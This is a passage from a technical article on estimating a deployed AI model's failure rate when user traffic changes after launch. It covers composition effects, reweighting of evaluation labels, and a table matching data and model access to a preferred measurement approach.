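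A new model can also change the traffic. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which 100 users ask each of two models for help with a routine email. Both models fail on 10% of routine requests. On difficult requests, the old model fails 70% of the time and the new one 30%. But the new model writes much better routine emails, so most of its users move on to a difficult request, while most of the old model's users ask for another routine email. On the next request, the new model fails 27.8% of the time and the old one 16.7%, even though the new model is at least as good at both kinds of request.

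Replaying the old model's traffic would correctly show that the new model is better on the same prompts. It would not predict the failure rate after launch. Li separates the change in the rate into a performance effect, which compares the two models on the old traffic, and a composition effect:

composition effect = Σ [Q_new(x) − Q_old(x)] μ_new(x)

The composition effect is at most the share of traffic that changes type, multiplied by the gap between the new model's highest and lowest failure rates. If the performance effect is at least that large, both comparisons favour the same model. In the three-type example, suppose a new model has the same failure rates but attracts more attackers, moving 0.2% of traffic from ordinary to adversarial. The overall failure rate then rises from 58 to 78 per 100,000. Li suggests estimating the likely shift from earlier launches, and warns that broad categories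 can hide part of it.

Li's paper is theoretical, but the error decomposition from Williams and colleagues gives some evidence of the problem's size. The change in prompts between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 includes any adaptation by users in the period they measured, and it changed no category's rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. But those were similar models in the same product, and a model with new abilities could attract very different requests.

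Only a live launch, such as giving the new model to a small random group of users, can directly measure how users adapt to it. This exposes those users to the model's failures and can still miss slow changes. For example, people who have learned that the old model is bad at a task may take weeks to try that task again.

### Choosing between the approaches

Reweighting evaluation labels makes the most sense when nobody can run the model on live prompts. The model may no longer be available, or the traffic may belong to customers whose contracts forbid replaying it. A developer that can replay its traffic should usually do so, and keep the evaluation set for finding failures and training the screen.

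| Access to live traffic | Labels | Access to the model | Preferable approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can replay it | Thousands of new labels | Can run it | Label a screened sample of live prompts, with known sampling probabilities |
| Can replay it | A few hundred new human labels | Can run it | Use a judge as the screen, have people check both flagged and unflagged responses, and report an upper limit |
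| Can replay only part of it, but can compute features for all of it | New labels on the part it can replay | Can run it | Replay that part and reweight it to match the whole |
| Can compute features only | Evaluation labels | Can run it, but not on live prompts | AIPW, if the estimate passes the checks; otherwise a range |
| Can compute features only | Old evaluation labels | No longer available | AIPW, with the same condition |
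| None, but the developer publishes average features or topic shares | New labels on public conversations | Public access | Replay public conversations and reweight them to the published figures |
| None | New labels on public conversations | Public access | Replay public conversations, and treat the result as a rough guide for ordinary chat only |
| None exists yet, because the product is new | Any | Can run it | Launch to a small group first, or give a worst-case range |
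| Any, for a harm rarer than about 1 in 200,000 | Any | Can run it | Targeted tests and extrapolation from near-failures, with no point estimate |
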